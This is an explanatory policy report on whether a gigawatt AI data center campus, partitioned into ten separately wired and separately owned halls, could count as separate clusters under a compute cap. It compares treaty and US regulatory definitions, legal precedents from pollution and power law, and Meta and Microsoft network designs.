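# Partitioning a gigawatt AI campus into separate halls under a compute cap

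## What would it mean to partition an AI campus?

An AI campus is a group of data center buildings on one site that share a power supply and hold the chips companies use to train and run AI models. The largest campuses operating in late 2026 have roughly a gigawatt of capacity, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Their owners can connect the buildings with optical fiber so that hundreds of thousands of chips train a single model. If governments agreed to limit the computing power that may be used on one model, owners could remove chips to comply, or they could offer to partition the campus. Partitioning would keep every building and chip but divide the campus into halls that cannot work together on one training run.

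An offer to partition the campus is worth accepting only if the halls stay separate. That depends on how much data the halls must exchange to train one model, how long a crew would need to restore the links, and whether an inspector would notice.

### Racks, halls and the networks between them

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. They come in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, and its processors draw over 100 kilowatts, around ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. The newer GB300 version has 18 trays of four GPUs each and nine trays of switches. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), the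 switches link every GPU in the rack to every other at up to 1.8 terabytes per second. These links form the innermost of three network layers.

The second layer connects the racks in one hall, meaning one building or large room of chips with its own internal network. Each GPU has much less bandwidth at this layer than inside its rack. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* counts four external ports on each tray of an NVL72 rack, one per GPU, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. That is 0.05 terabytes per second, or 1/36 of the 1.8 terabytes per second the GPU has inside the rack (1/18 if the 1.8 figure adds both directions together, as Nvidia's figures usually do).

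The third layer runs between halls, over fiber. Distance and extra switches add delay at each layer. In the network that Meta's engineers describe in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a message between racks in the same zone of a building has 7 times the delay of a message within a rack. The delay is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. The switches, fiber and transceivers (plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back) make up the fabric, the high-bandwidth network that carries training traffic. A partition removes the fabric's third layer and leaves the other two in place.

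### The reference campus

A one-gigawatt campus could be split into ten halls of 100 megawatts each. Epoch AI estimates that a 300-megawatt site has room for about 1,530 GB200 NVL72 racks. At that ratio, each hall would hold about 510 racks, or 36,700 GPUs, and all ten would hold about 367,000 GPUs.

A data center's power can be quoted as total power or as "IT power", the capacity available to the computing equipment. Rankings of data centers normally use IT power. Epoch AI's ratio gives about 196 kilowatts of total power per rack: 132 for the rack itself, a tenth more for other computing equipment, and then a factor of 1.35 for cooling and other overhead. A gigawatt of total power therefore provides about 740 megawatts of IT power. Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match a site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* equates 110,000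 GB200 GPUs with about 278,000 H100s, which puts the reference campus at roughly 930,000 H100-equivalents.

The five largest sites by IT power, in Epoch AI's current estimates, compare with it as follows.

| Campus | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
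| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Reference campus | | | about 740 | about 930,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The reference campus would rank fourth by power and third by computing power, so it is a realistic case and not an extreme one. Abilene is the closest real parallel. It has eight buildings of 103 megawatts of IT power each, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts about 50,000 GB200 GPUs in the first of them, a third more than in a reference hall. (Oracle had confirmed delivery of six buildings by September 2026. That the last two are running is Epoch AI's estimate.)

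Epoch AI estimates these numbers from satellite images, permits, cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so neighbors in the table could easily be in the wrong order. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Colossus 2 was at 946 megawatts in August, and Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power on one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, due in 2028, would have 2,263 megawatts of IT power, about three times as much as the reference campus.

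The table also doesn't show whether the buildings on a site form a single cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common chip owner or operator as one data center, and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". A site with a million chips may hold one cluster or several, and its size doesn't show which.

### Why training needs the links and inference does not

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training starts from more or less random values and improves them in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and work backward to calculate how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the error. These results, one number per parameter, form the gradient. A program called the optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error,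 and the next step starts from the new values.

To use more chips, engineers make several complete copies of the model, or replicas, and give each its own share of the batch. Suppose each of the ten halls runs one replica. They all start a step with the same parameters *w*, but since each has processed different text, they arrive at ten different gradients, *g*₁ to *g*₁₀. The halls exchange these, and every replica applies the same average (η is the size of the step):

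*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₀) / 10

Real optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, but the principle is the same. After the update, all ten replicas are again identical, and the campus has in effect processed one batch ten times as large. If the halls skip the exchange, each replica applies only its own gradient, and the replicas diverge. Cutting the links could matter only because the owner would end the run with ten different models, each trained on a tenth of the text, instead of one model trained on all of it.

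In synchronous training, the usual method, this exchange happens at every step. Salpekar and colleagues describe it at the scale of 98,000 GPUs. They settled on 10 to 20 replicas of thousands of GPUs each, with steps of about 20 seconds. Each replica stays inside one building because traffic within a replica is sensitive to delay, and only the exchange of gradients crosses between buildings. Cutting the links between halls therefore stops only the gradient exchange. The replicas stay intact, so each hall can still train a model by itself.

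An owner might try to get around frequent exchanges by making each batch enormous, so that a run has only a few steps. This works up to a point. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, more text per step hardly improves the gradient, and the extra computation goes to waste. Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical run on ten gigawatts with batches at that limit, 1.1 billion tokens (fragments of words) apiece. The run still needed about 1.8 million updates, one every five seconds or so for 100 days. Each update starts from the result of the one before, so the halls cannot simply save up their exchanges for the end. (Methods that let replicas work alone for many steps and then merge their changes do exist, and they are the most serious technical threat to a partition.)

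Inference, the running of a finished model, does not change the parameters, so there are no gradients to exchange. A large model may still occupy many GPUs, which exchange data for every word they produce. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes these messages as small to medium-size, a few megabytes per operation in one common case, and says that quick delivery matters most for them. Copies of the model that serve different users need not communicate, so ten separated halls could serve about as many customers as ten connected ones.

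### Which kind of compute cap a partition could satisfy

A compute cap can apply to a training run, a cluster or a facility, and which of these it covers largely determines whether partitioning a campus is useful.

A cap per run limits the total arithmetic operations used to train one model, however long the training takes. Epoch AI assumes that an NVL72 rack performs at most 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 8-bit precision and that a training run achieves 30% of that maximum. On those assumptions, the reference campus could put 4.8 × 10²⁷ operations into one model in 100 days, and a single hall could put in 4.8 × 10²⁶. The single hall's total is about what xAI used for Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, the connected campus would reach it in three weeks and a single hall in seven months.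 Partitioning would therefore make a violation take ten times as long, which gives inspectors time, but a patient operator could still exceed the cap.

Partitioning is relevant to a cap per cluster, which limits the operations per second that a set of linked chips can perform. The campus has a peak of 1.8 × 10²¹ operations per second, and each hall has a tenth of that. Under a cap of, say, 2 × 10²⁰, the campus as a whole would be at nine times the limit, but each separated hall would be just within it. Whether the campus complies would then depend on how the legal text defines "linked".

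A per-facility cap covers all the chips on a site, whether or not they are connected. Partitioning a campus that exceeds the cap therefore doesn't bring it into compliance, and the operator has to remove chips from the site.

Owners have a financial reason to argue for the cluster version. Epoch AI estimates that a rack costs about $3 million, so the reference campus contains some $15 billion of racks in buildings that cost perhaps $9 billion. Reducing the campus to the size of one hall would mean removing nine racks in ten, or close to $14 billion of equipment. The links are cheap by comparison. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt scenario, a 4,800-kilometer fiber network between 23 sites cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and halls on one campus are only a short walk apart. A partitioned campus could also keep earning money from inference, and the owner could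 reconnect it if the agreement collapsed. The problem for an inspector is that an owner who cuts the links seems to give up little and could probably replace them cheaply.

A partitioned campus would not be harmless. Partitioning can at most stop ten halls from working as a single cluster, and each hall is itself a large cluster by any standard except that of the very biggest sites. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model that went through four weeks of large-scale reinforcement learning (a late stage of training in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks) on about 10,500 GB300 GPUs, less than a third of the number in one reference hall.

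### Cutting, sealing and separate owners

An owner who wanted to make the offer credible would probably combine three measures.

The first is to cut the fabric, which means removing the fiber and transceivers that connect the switches of one hall to those of another. The cut has to be thorough, because ten halls form 45 pairs but a chain of nine links is enough to connect them all, and training does not need a direct link between every pair. In the method that Salpekar and colleagues use for exchanging gradients, the replicas form a ring and each GPU sends data only to its neighbor. Isolating one hall is not enough either, since the other nine can continue training without it. Meta's system already continues training when a replica drops out, because at 100,000 GPUs something fails every 18 minutes. The halls can hardly be cut off completely, though, because those that serve customers need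 a connection to the outside world. A workable partition therefore also needs an interconnect limit, an enforced ceiling on the data that may still pass between groups of chips.

After the crew leaves, inspectors would put tamper-evident seals on the empty ports, the patch panels and the ducts that held the fiber. Seals leave evidence of tampering for the next inspector to find, but they don't stop anyone from reconnecting two halls. Their value therefore depends on the interval between inspections and on the restoration time, which is the time from a decision to reconnect the halls until they can exchange training traffic again. If restoration takes a weekend and inspectors come twice a year, the halls could exchange training traffic for months before an inspector found the broken seals.

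The remaining measure is to give the halls to different owners, so that no single party could order a joint run. For a joint training run, however, control over the software matters more than ownership of the hardware, and the owner and user of the chips can be different companies. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 18 operating buildings whose chips all belong to Amazon and all serve Anthropic. Colossus 2 has one owner and three users. Transferring the chips in ten halls to ten different companies would change little if all ten rented them to the same AI developer, whose engineers would decide what ran in every hall.

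## When do separate wiring and separate owners make halls count as separate?

A cap on clusters requires a definition of a cluster, which drafters can base on where the chips are, what connects them or who controls them. That choice can decide how the reference campus is classified before anyone inspects its cabling. Under one detailed draft treaty, the ten halls remain one cluster however thoroughly the owner cuts the fiber between them. Under a US order that stood until January 2025, the owner could have taken the whole gigawatt campus outside the definition by cutting some additional links.

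### A treaty under which sharing a site is enough

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers expect AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt such work. Their unit of regulation is the "covered chip cluster". A set of chips falls under the term if its computing power exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count together as a networked cluster if any one of these conditions holds:

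- they are "physically co-located";
- the bandwidth between separate machines, added up, exceeds 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

Under the first condition, ten halls on one site are a networked cluster in the draft's sense even if no network joins them. One of the draft's examples is three eight-GPU H100 servers (24 chips) in the same building, with no mention of a cable between them. But the draft doesn't specify a distance for "co-located", so a lawyer could argue that two halls at opposite ends of a large campus don't qualify.

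Counting the halls as separate would not help the owner, because each hall would still far exceed the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A GB200 GPU is worth about 2.5 H100s, so seven of them exceed it. One rack is about 11 times the threshold, and one hall is about 5,800 times. To get every piece under the threshold, the owner would have to divide the campus into some 58,000 pieces and scatter them. Article V forbids that as well, since states may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to take them out of the definition. Smaller stocks can stay unmonitored only as long as nobody networks them together or rotates them among sites.

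A covered cluster doesn't have to close, because large data centers may stay where they are, in private hands, if inspectors can monitor them. But the draft also bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. On the assumptions used for the reference campus, a single hall would reach that limit in five hours and a single rack in about three and a half months. Partitioning therefore gives the owner no right to train anything. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article VII lets the coalition's technical body restrict interconnect bandwidth at monitored facilities. Inspectors might therefore still require partitioning, by demanding that an operator cut links as a condition of running the halls. The owner's wiring would already be on file, since governments must submit a register of chips and their interconnects and update it every 90 days.

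### Why the draft gained a memory threshold

The original draft counted only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the gap this left. An evader could secretly collect thousands of GPUs in small nodes, keep each node below 16 H100-equivalents, and train one model across all of them over the internet. The drafters had picked 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, and they had assumed that training over such connections would be impractically slow. (Low-communication training weakens that assumption.)

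Such a network was already illegal under the third condition because its nodes worked together, but that was hard to prove. An inspector who found one node would see a legal number of chips, and the operator could deny that they were part of anything larger. MIRI's researcher reviewed the published experiments, built a simulator of training over many small nodes, and concluded that a memory limit would help. MIRI estimates that the 1,280-gigabyte threshold nearly doubles the cost of evasion and forces the evader to use five times as many nodes.

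Nvidia's older A100 chip has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed, so 50 of them fit under the computing threshold but only 16 fit under the memory threshold. The change hardly matters for the GB200, because about seven chips reach either threshold.

A partitioned campus would raise the same problem of proof. The third condition, working together, is the most accurate of the three because it is what a cluster cap is meant to prevent, but it is also the hardest to establish. An inspector can check location on a map and bandwidth by counting and testing cables. To show that two halls shared a training run, the inspector needs evidence about the jobs themselves, which the operator has good reason to keep private. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by covering everything on the site, including halls that really are separate.

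### An American definition that required both

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used location and bandwidth to define a computing cluster, but it required both, whereas either is enough in MIRI's draft. The order imposed a reporting duty and no cap. It applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

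Under this definition, cutting links changes the result. The connected campus, at 1.8 × 10²¹ operations per second, is one cluster at 18 times the threshold. Partitioning it creates ten clusters of 1.8 × 10²⁰ each, all still large enough to report. If the owner then divides each hall in two, the campus becomes 20 compartments of 255 racks, each with a maximum of 9.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. None of these is a reportable cluster, although the full gigawatt of chips is still on the site. The chips run 4-bit operations twice as fast as the 8-bit ones counted here, so if the regulator counted 4-bit operations, the owner would need 40 compartments to stay below the threshold.

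The order also required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a mark that half a hall would pass in about six weeks. A rule on training runs can therefore cover some of what a rule on clusters misses, provided the government learns of the run.

The order uses the word "transitively", so halls linked only through other halls count as one cluster. An owner therefore can't escape the definition by removing most of the links and keeping a chain.

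The speed limit has a worse flaw, because the order doesn't specify whether 100 Gbit/s applies to each link or to all links combined. If it applies to each link, an owner could run a thousand parallel links of exactly 100 Gbit/s between two halls, and the halls would still count as separate. MIRI's wording avoids this by adding up the bandwidth between machines. Any treaty that lets halls keep some connection would need to do the same.

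The order also did not define "a single datacenter". Epoch AI's counting rule, which groups nearby buildings with a common owner or operator, would make the reference campus one data center. An owner could instead call each building its own data center, which would make even the fully connected campus ten clusters. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have removed that argument. It dropped location and defined a cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", with a maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2024). The rule had not taken effect when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

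The three texts give different answers for the same buildings.

| Text | Ten linked halls | Ten halls, links cut | 20 half-halls, links cut | Two such campuses joined by fast fiber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
| Executive Order 14110 | One cluster, if the campus is a "single datacenter" | Ten clusters | No reportable cluster | Two clusters |
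| Proposed rule of 2024 | One cluster | Ten clusters | No reportable cluster | One cluster |

The last column shows why location alone is an unreliable test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips in preference to sites, partly because advances in distributed training will let many data centers effectively act as one. A rule that requires a shared site would miss those data centers. A rule that treats a shared site as sufficient, like MIRI's first condition, makes the opposite error and counts ten unconnected halls as a single machine. That second error does little harm in a treaty that aims to monitor nearly every AI chip in the world, but it defeats the purpose of a cap that is supposed to let a partitioned campus keep operating.

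### Fixed sets, where the status travels with the chip

All these definitions depend on how the chips are installed, which can change quickly. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed a category that depends on the chip itself, the Fixed Set, as one possible ground for exempting chips from US export controls. The manufacturer builds or configures each chip so that it can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in a set chosen in advance. The buyer can use the set as a small cluster but cannot combine it with other sets into a supercomputer.

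Selling chips in fixed sets means the legal test applies to the product instead of the building. An official can decide once, at the sale, whether a set is small enough, and the answer stays the same if the buyer moves the racks, sells them or lays new fiber between them. The idea is still discussed, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists it among the possible ways to enforce export rules through hardware.

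On the reference campus, a hall whose chips formed one fixed set would be separate in a stronger sense than a hall with sealed ports, because a crew could not undo the separation by running new fiber. But the owner has already bought the chips, and hardware that could restrict its own connections needs years of development. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for governance mechanisms built into chips, though they think engineers could retrofit chips whose locations are already known in one to two years. Until then, a legal category of fixed sets would apply mainly to campuses that don't exist yet. The category also doesn't settle how much a group of sets can achieve together over the slow links that remain, which depends on how small the sets are and how low the ceiling on the links between them is.

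### Four companies and one developer

Separate ownership is supposed to provide a reason why nobody would reconnect the halls, which wiring rules don't. But the way companies already organize large campuses suggests that the number of owners may mean little.

Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company, owns the land at Stargate Abilene in Texas, making it the fourth company involved alongside Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI. An official who checked the land title, construction permits, GPU invoices and user accounts would find four different companies, although all the machines work for one AI developer.

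In 2026 an AI developer agreed to rent out capacity on its campus to rivals. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, according to Alderson (2026) in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, and agreed in May to rent capacity at its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and can leave on three months' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters and the companies' stock market filings. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 GPUs, as 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reports.

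At Abilene, several companies serve one user, while SpaceX is one company with several competing users, including Anthropic and Google. Abilene's chips are more likely to end up in one training run, because Anthropic and Google don't want to train a model together, at least today. A rule that counts owners would wrongly rate Abilene as more divided.

Colossus 1 also shows that an owner with the legal right to join two sites can fail to do so for engineering reasons. SpaceX had trouble using the site with its other data centers because of delays on the connection and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. 虎嗅网 similarly reports that xAI had installed several generations of GPU side by side, found it hard to train its Grok models on the mixture, and moved the work to Colossus 2. An inspector shouldn't rely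 on such failures at the reference campus, though, because its ten halls have identical racks and stand next to each other.

AI developers now routinely rent from many owners at once. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* names SpaceX and Google among Anthropic's suppliers, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes reported talks with Meta, another rival. A developer used to such deals would not find it strange to sign ten leases for ten halls on one campus.

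*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) sorts training runs by how many parties supply the chips and how many places the chips are in. It gives examples of three of the four combinations. xAI trained Grok 3 as one party in one place, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 as one party across several sites, and the volunteers behind INTELLECT-1 were many parties in many places. The fourth combination, many parties in one place, is marked with a question mark. A partitioned campus with ten owners and a single tenant would nearly fit it.

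### What an independent operator would add

Separate owners still matter, because they make it harder for a developer who rents two halls to reconnect them. If one company runs both halls, a manager can give one instruction to one crew. If two unrelated companies run them with their own staff, each company's network administrator has to open ports on its switches, and each company's security desk has to let technicians in to fit the transceivers. Each company would also be breaking the agreement itself, and would have to keep its employees quiet about it.

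That last point matters somewhat because employees talk. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers and gives them confidential channels. MIRI counts on them to expose secret networks of small nodes, which would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites. This protection is much weaker on a campus, where two halls could be joined with the help of perhaps a dozen people in each company, most of whom would need to know only that a customer had ordered a cable.

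An independent operator also has a motive to report a breach, if the penalties for silence are heavy enough, but the rent gives it a reason to stay silent. At the price per GPU that Google pays SpaceX, a reference hall would bring in about $300 million a month, so an operator who reported its tenant would be risking more than $3.5 billion a year. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Rent may also outweigh rivalry, since SpaceX and Anthropic signed their lease despite real grievances. 虎嗅网 describes how xAI spent months training its own coding model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, and how its engineers found ways to continue after Anthropic cut off their access.

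Independence also has to extend to companies that aren't usually thought of as operators. Ten hall owners may hire the same maintenance firm, whose technicians then have passes to all ten buildings. The owners probably also share a landlord, who controls the ground and ducts between the halls, where a new cable would go. If a partition relies on separate ownership, the company that controls the ducts needs more scrutiny than any hall owner. Shared power and cooling contracts matter less because they don't provide a way to send gradients between halls.

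A single tenant is the larger loophole, because it can try to coordinate work across all ten halls over whatever connections they legitimately keep. Kryś and colleagues describe a related practice, "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that each one sees a job below the legal threshold. They think it might be possible to detect this from the volume of data a group of chips exchanges and the addresses it communicates with, but consider it hard unless the providers share information. Ten independent hall operators would have the same difficulty, since each sees only one customer sending traffic out of one building at intervals. Those intervals can be long. During the training of INTELLECT-1, the participants synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and they could have waited longer. Only someone with the logs of all ten halls could notice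 that the bursts coincide, and splitting the ownership of the campus makes it less likely that anyone has them all, because each operator keeps its own.

The law can require operators to disclose their tenants. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report any foreign customer that trained a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities. To cover customers who bought through middlemen, the companies would also bar foreign resellers that refused to pass on the same information. A cap on clusters could use the same approach, apply it to domestic customers too, and require each hall operator to name the company that ultimately decides what its chips compute.

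Separate owners offer little protection against a government that wants to reunite the campus. Scher and Thiergart assume that the most capable violators will be states, and that states will be involved in the largest AI projects. A government could order ten companies to combine their halls as easily as it could order one, or pass a law requiring them to cooperate, so separate ownership gives the other side of a treaty no reason to be reassured. MIRI's draft accordingly puts its duties on states, which may neither exceed the limits nor let anyone in their jurisdiction do so.

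### How older laws deal with split facilities

Businesses have long divided facilities to stay below regulatory thresholds, and two American laws have produced usable tests for whether the parts count as separate. These laws regulate air pollution and electricity, so the analogy to a compute cap is limited, but the methods of evasion are similar.

The Clean Air Act puts heavier requirements on "major" sources of pollution, which gives a company a reason to present one large plant as several small ones. Under the regulations of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), activities form a single source if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under the control of the same person or of persons under common control. All three conditions have to hold. (The backup generators of a data center fall under this test already, so a regulator may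 have to decide whether the halls are one facility for the purposes of diesel exhaust long before anyone decides it for computing.)

In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled two to one against EPA in *Summit Petroleum v. EPA*, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical nearness and that distant facilities do not become adjacent by working together. Summit owned a gas processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells that fed it through underground pipes. The wells were spread over 43 square miles, some of them eight miles from the plant. EPA had treated the plant and wells as one source because they worked together.

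If a compute rule defines a site only by location, a court may refuse to consider whether facilities work together. Under that reading, two campuses that train one model over a fast fiber link would be separate for the same reason as Summit's wells. MIRI's draft avoids this problem because it includes a separate condition for joint work.

EPA's reading of "control" is even more useful. In a 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a neighboring plant that planned to process its gas, the agency defined control as one company's power to dictate another's decisions that could affect compliance with pollution rules. The plant depended on the landfill for its raw material, but neither company could dictate such decisions to the other, so EPA advised that they were not under common control.

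On a campus, the relevant power is the power to decide whether two halls work on the same job. OpenAI has this power at Abilene without owning the chips, so the buildings would count as one cluster. A landlord who only supplies ten halls with electricity does not have it. Ten operators with ten unrelated tenants would count as separate. Colossus 1 is harder to classify, because Anthropic decides what runs on the chips it rents, but Musk has called the arrangement short-term and suggested that SpaceX may take the capacity back. A treaty would have to specify whether a power to recover the chips later counts as control today.

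The second law is the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). It gives small renewable power plants favorable treatment, including a right to sell to the local utility, as long as the capacity at one site does not exceed 80 megawatts. Developers of larger projects therefore had a reason to split them. For decades, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) treated plants as being at one site if they ran on the same energy source, had the same or affiliated owners, and stood within a mile of each other.

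In 2012, the Northern Laramie Range Alliance, which opposed two wind farms that one developer was planning in Wyoming, asked FERC to treat them as a single project over the limit. The farms were to be close together and roughly 50 megawatts each. FERC refused because they were more than a mile apart, and it held that under the rule no other evidence of a connection could make them one project.

The one-mile line was easy to apply, but opponents complained that developers were evading it by spacing their projects just over a mile apart. In 2020 FERC replaced the single line with three zones. Affiliated plants within a mile of each other still count as one site, and those ten miles or more apart count as separate sites. Neither rule can be contested. For distances in between, FERC presumes that the plants are separate, but an objector can try to prove otherwise. FERC will consider evidence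 such as shared control systems, shared grid connections, common financing, a common operator, sales to the same utility, and contracts signed within twelve months of each other.

### Which of these tests fit halls

The industrial group test doesn't help here, since every hall is in the same business. A distance test like FERC's inner zone would reproduce MIRI's result for any owner or group of affiliates, treating all their halls on a campus as one site regardless of wiring. But an owner could easily avoid this, because PURPA combines only plants with the same or affiliated owners. Halls owned by ten unaffiliated companies would count as separate even if they all had the same tenant.

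FERC's middle zone carries over better, with the presumption reversed. Halls on one campus could count as a single cluster unless the operators prove that they are separate. The burden would then fall on the parties who hold the cable plans, switch settings and leases. Inspectors would not have to prove joint work from the outside, a requirement that weakened MIRI's third condition. The operators would have to show both that no path between the halls, direct or through other halls, exceeds the permitted total bandwidth, and that no company has the power to put two halls on one job. Both proofs are needed because separate tenants with a live fabric between their halls could arrange a joint run by signing a contract, while a single tenant without that fabric could make one possible by adding a cable.

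FERC's list of evidence applies to halls with little change. Leases to the same developer take the place of sales to the same utility, and a common scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) takes the place of shared control systems. Timing is also evidence. If an owner sells nine halls to nine new companies in the month after a cap takes effect, and the same lender finances every purchase, an official has good reason to suspect that the campus has changed only on paper.

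The tenant of a hall can change at three months' notice, as the Anthropic lease shows, so two halls that were separate in spring can be under one developer's control by summer with every seal intact. None of these precedents had to deal with this problem, because wind farms and Summit's wells stay where they are. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice, and approval, before anyone transfers AI chips. A test based on control would need the same requirements for leases.

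## How are the halls connected, and what does ordinary training send between them?

An operator must find every path between two halls before it can prove that none exceeds the permitted bandwidth. The training fabric is the largest, but storage, management and internet connections also run between halls. The operator and the inspector also need to know how much traffic a joint training run requires, since a limit above that amount would not prevent it.

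The links are fast enough that their speeds are easier to give in units larger than gigabits per second (Gbit/s). A terabit per second (Tbit/s) is 1,000 Gbit/s, and a petabit per second (Pbit/s) is 1,000 Tbit/s. A standard fast link, with a transceiver at each end, carries 800 Gbit/s in each direction.

### Meta's network above the buildings

Meta's engineers have published two designs for joining buildings. In the older one, which Meta built for Llama 4, three layers of switches connect the GPUs within a building. Cables run directly from each building's top layer to that of every other building, in what Si and colleagues call a fully connected mesh. To isolate one building, a crew would have to disconnect its cables to all the others.

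Meta's Prometheus campus has a separate layer of switches that joins the networks of the individual buildings. Meta calls this layer backend aggregation, or BAG, and describes it as a "super spine" above the building networks. In one example, five buildings each have an "edge pod", a group of switches whose cables lead up to the BAG layer. A crew could partition such a campus by removing the cables between the edge pods and the BAG. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the first phase of the cluster as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models, so the network is already in use.

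A BAG switch is a large chassis with up to 432 ports of 800 Gbit/s. Each region has its own BAG layer, and Meta provides 16 to 48 Pbit/s between two regions, the capacity of 20,000 to 60,000 such ports. Meta also encrypts the links between BAG switches, so an inspector who tapped one could measure how much data passed but not read it.

Even this network is slower between buildings than within them. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) explains that connecting every GPU to every other at full speed would take a fourth layer of switches and an exorbitant number of transceivers, so companies build islands with full bandwidth inside and less bandwidth between them. Engineers express the difference as an oversubscription ratio. Meta gives 4.5 to 1 as typical for the connection from a building network to the BAG, which means that the building's GPUs could together send 4.5 times as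 much data as the links out of the building can carry. The ratio was 7 to 1 in Meta's Llama 3 network and 2.8 to 1 in its Llama 4 network.

The 510 racks in a reference hall have external ports totaling 14.7 Pbit/s. With Meta's ratio of 4.5 to 1, the hall would have about 3.3 Pbit/s of capacity to the rest of the campus, or about 4,100 links of 800 Gbit/s. Ten halls would have 41,000 links, enough to fill about 95 BAG chassis. Partitioning the campus would require removing, or at least disconnecting, all of this equipment.

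### Microsoft's flat network and its long-distance links

According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, each Fairwater site runs as one cluster on a "single flat network" with only two layers of switches and 800 Gbit/s per GPU. The sites therefore have no separate layer between halls to remove. In such a network, the upper switches serve racks across the whole site. If it extended over ten halls, a crew separating them would have to assign each upper switch to one hall and recable the racks to match. An inspector would then need the cable plan for the whole site, because any upper switch cabled to two halls would still join them.

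Microsoft also connects its sites over a dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN (wide-area network). The first two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company designed them to work together on a single training job. Epoch AI puts the Wisconsin site at 369 megawatts of IT power. Together with Atlanta's 636 megawatts, that is about a third more than the reference campus.

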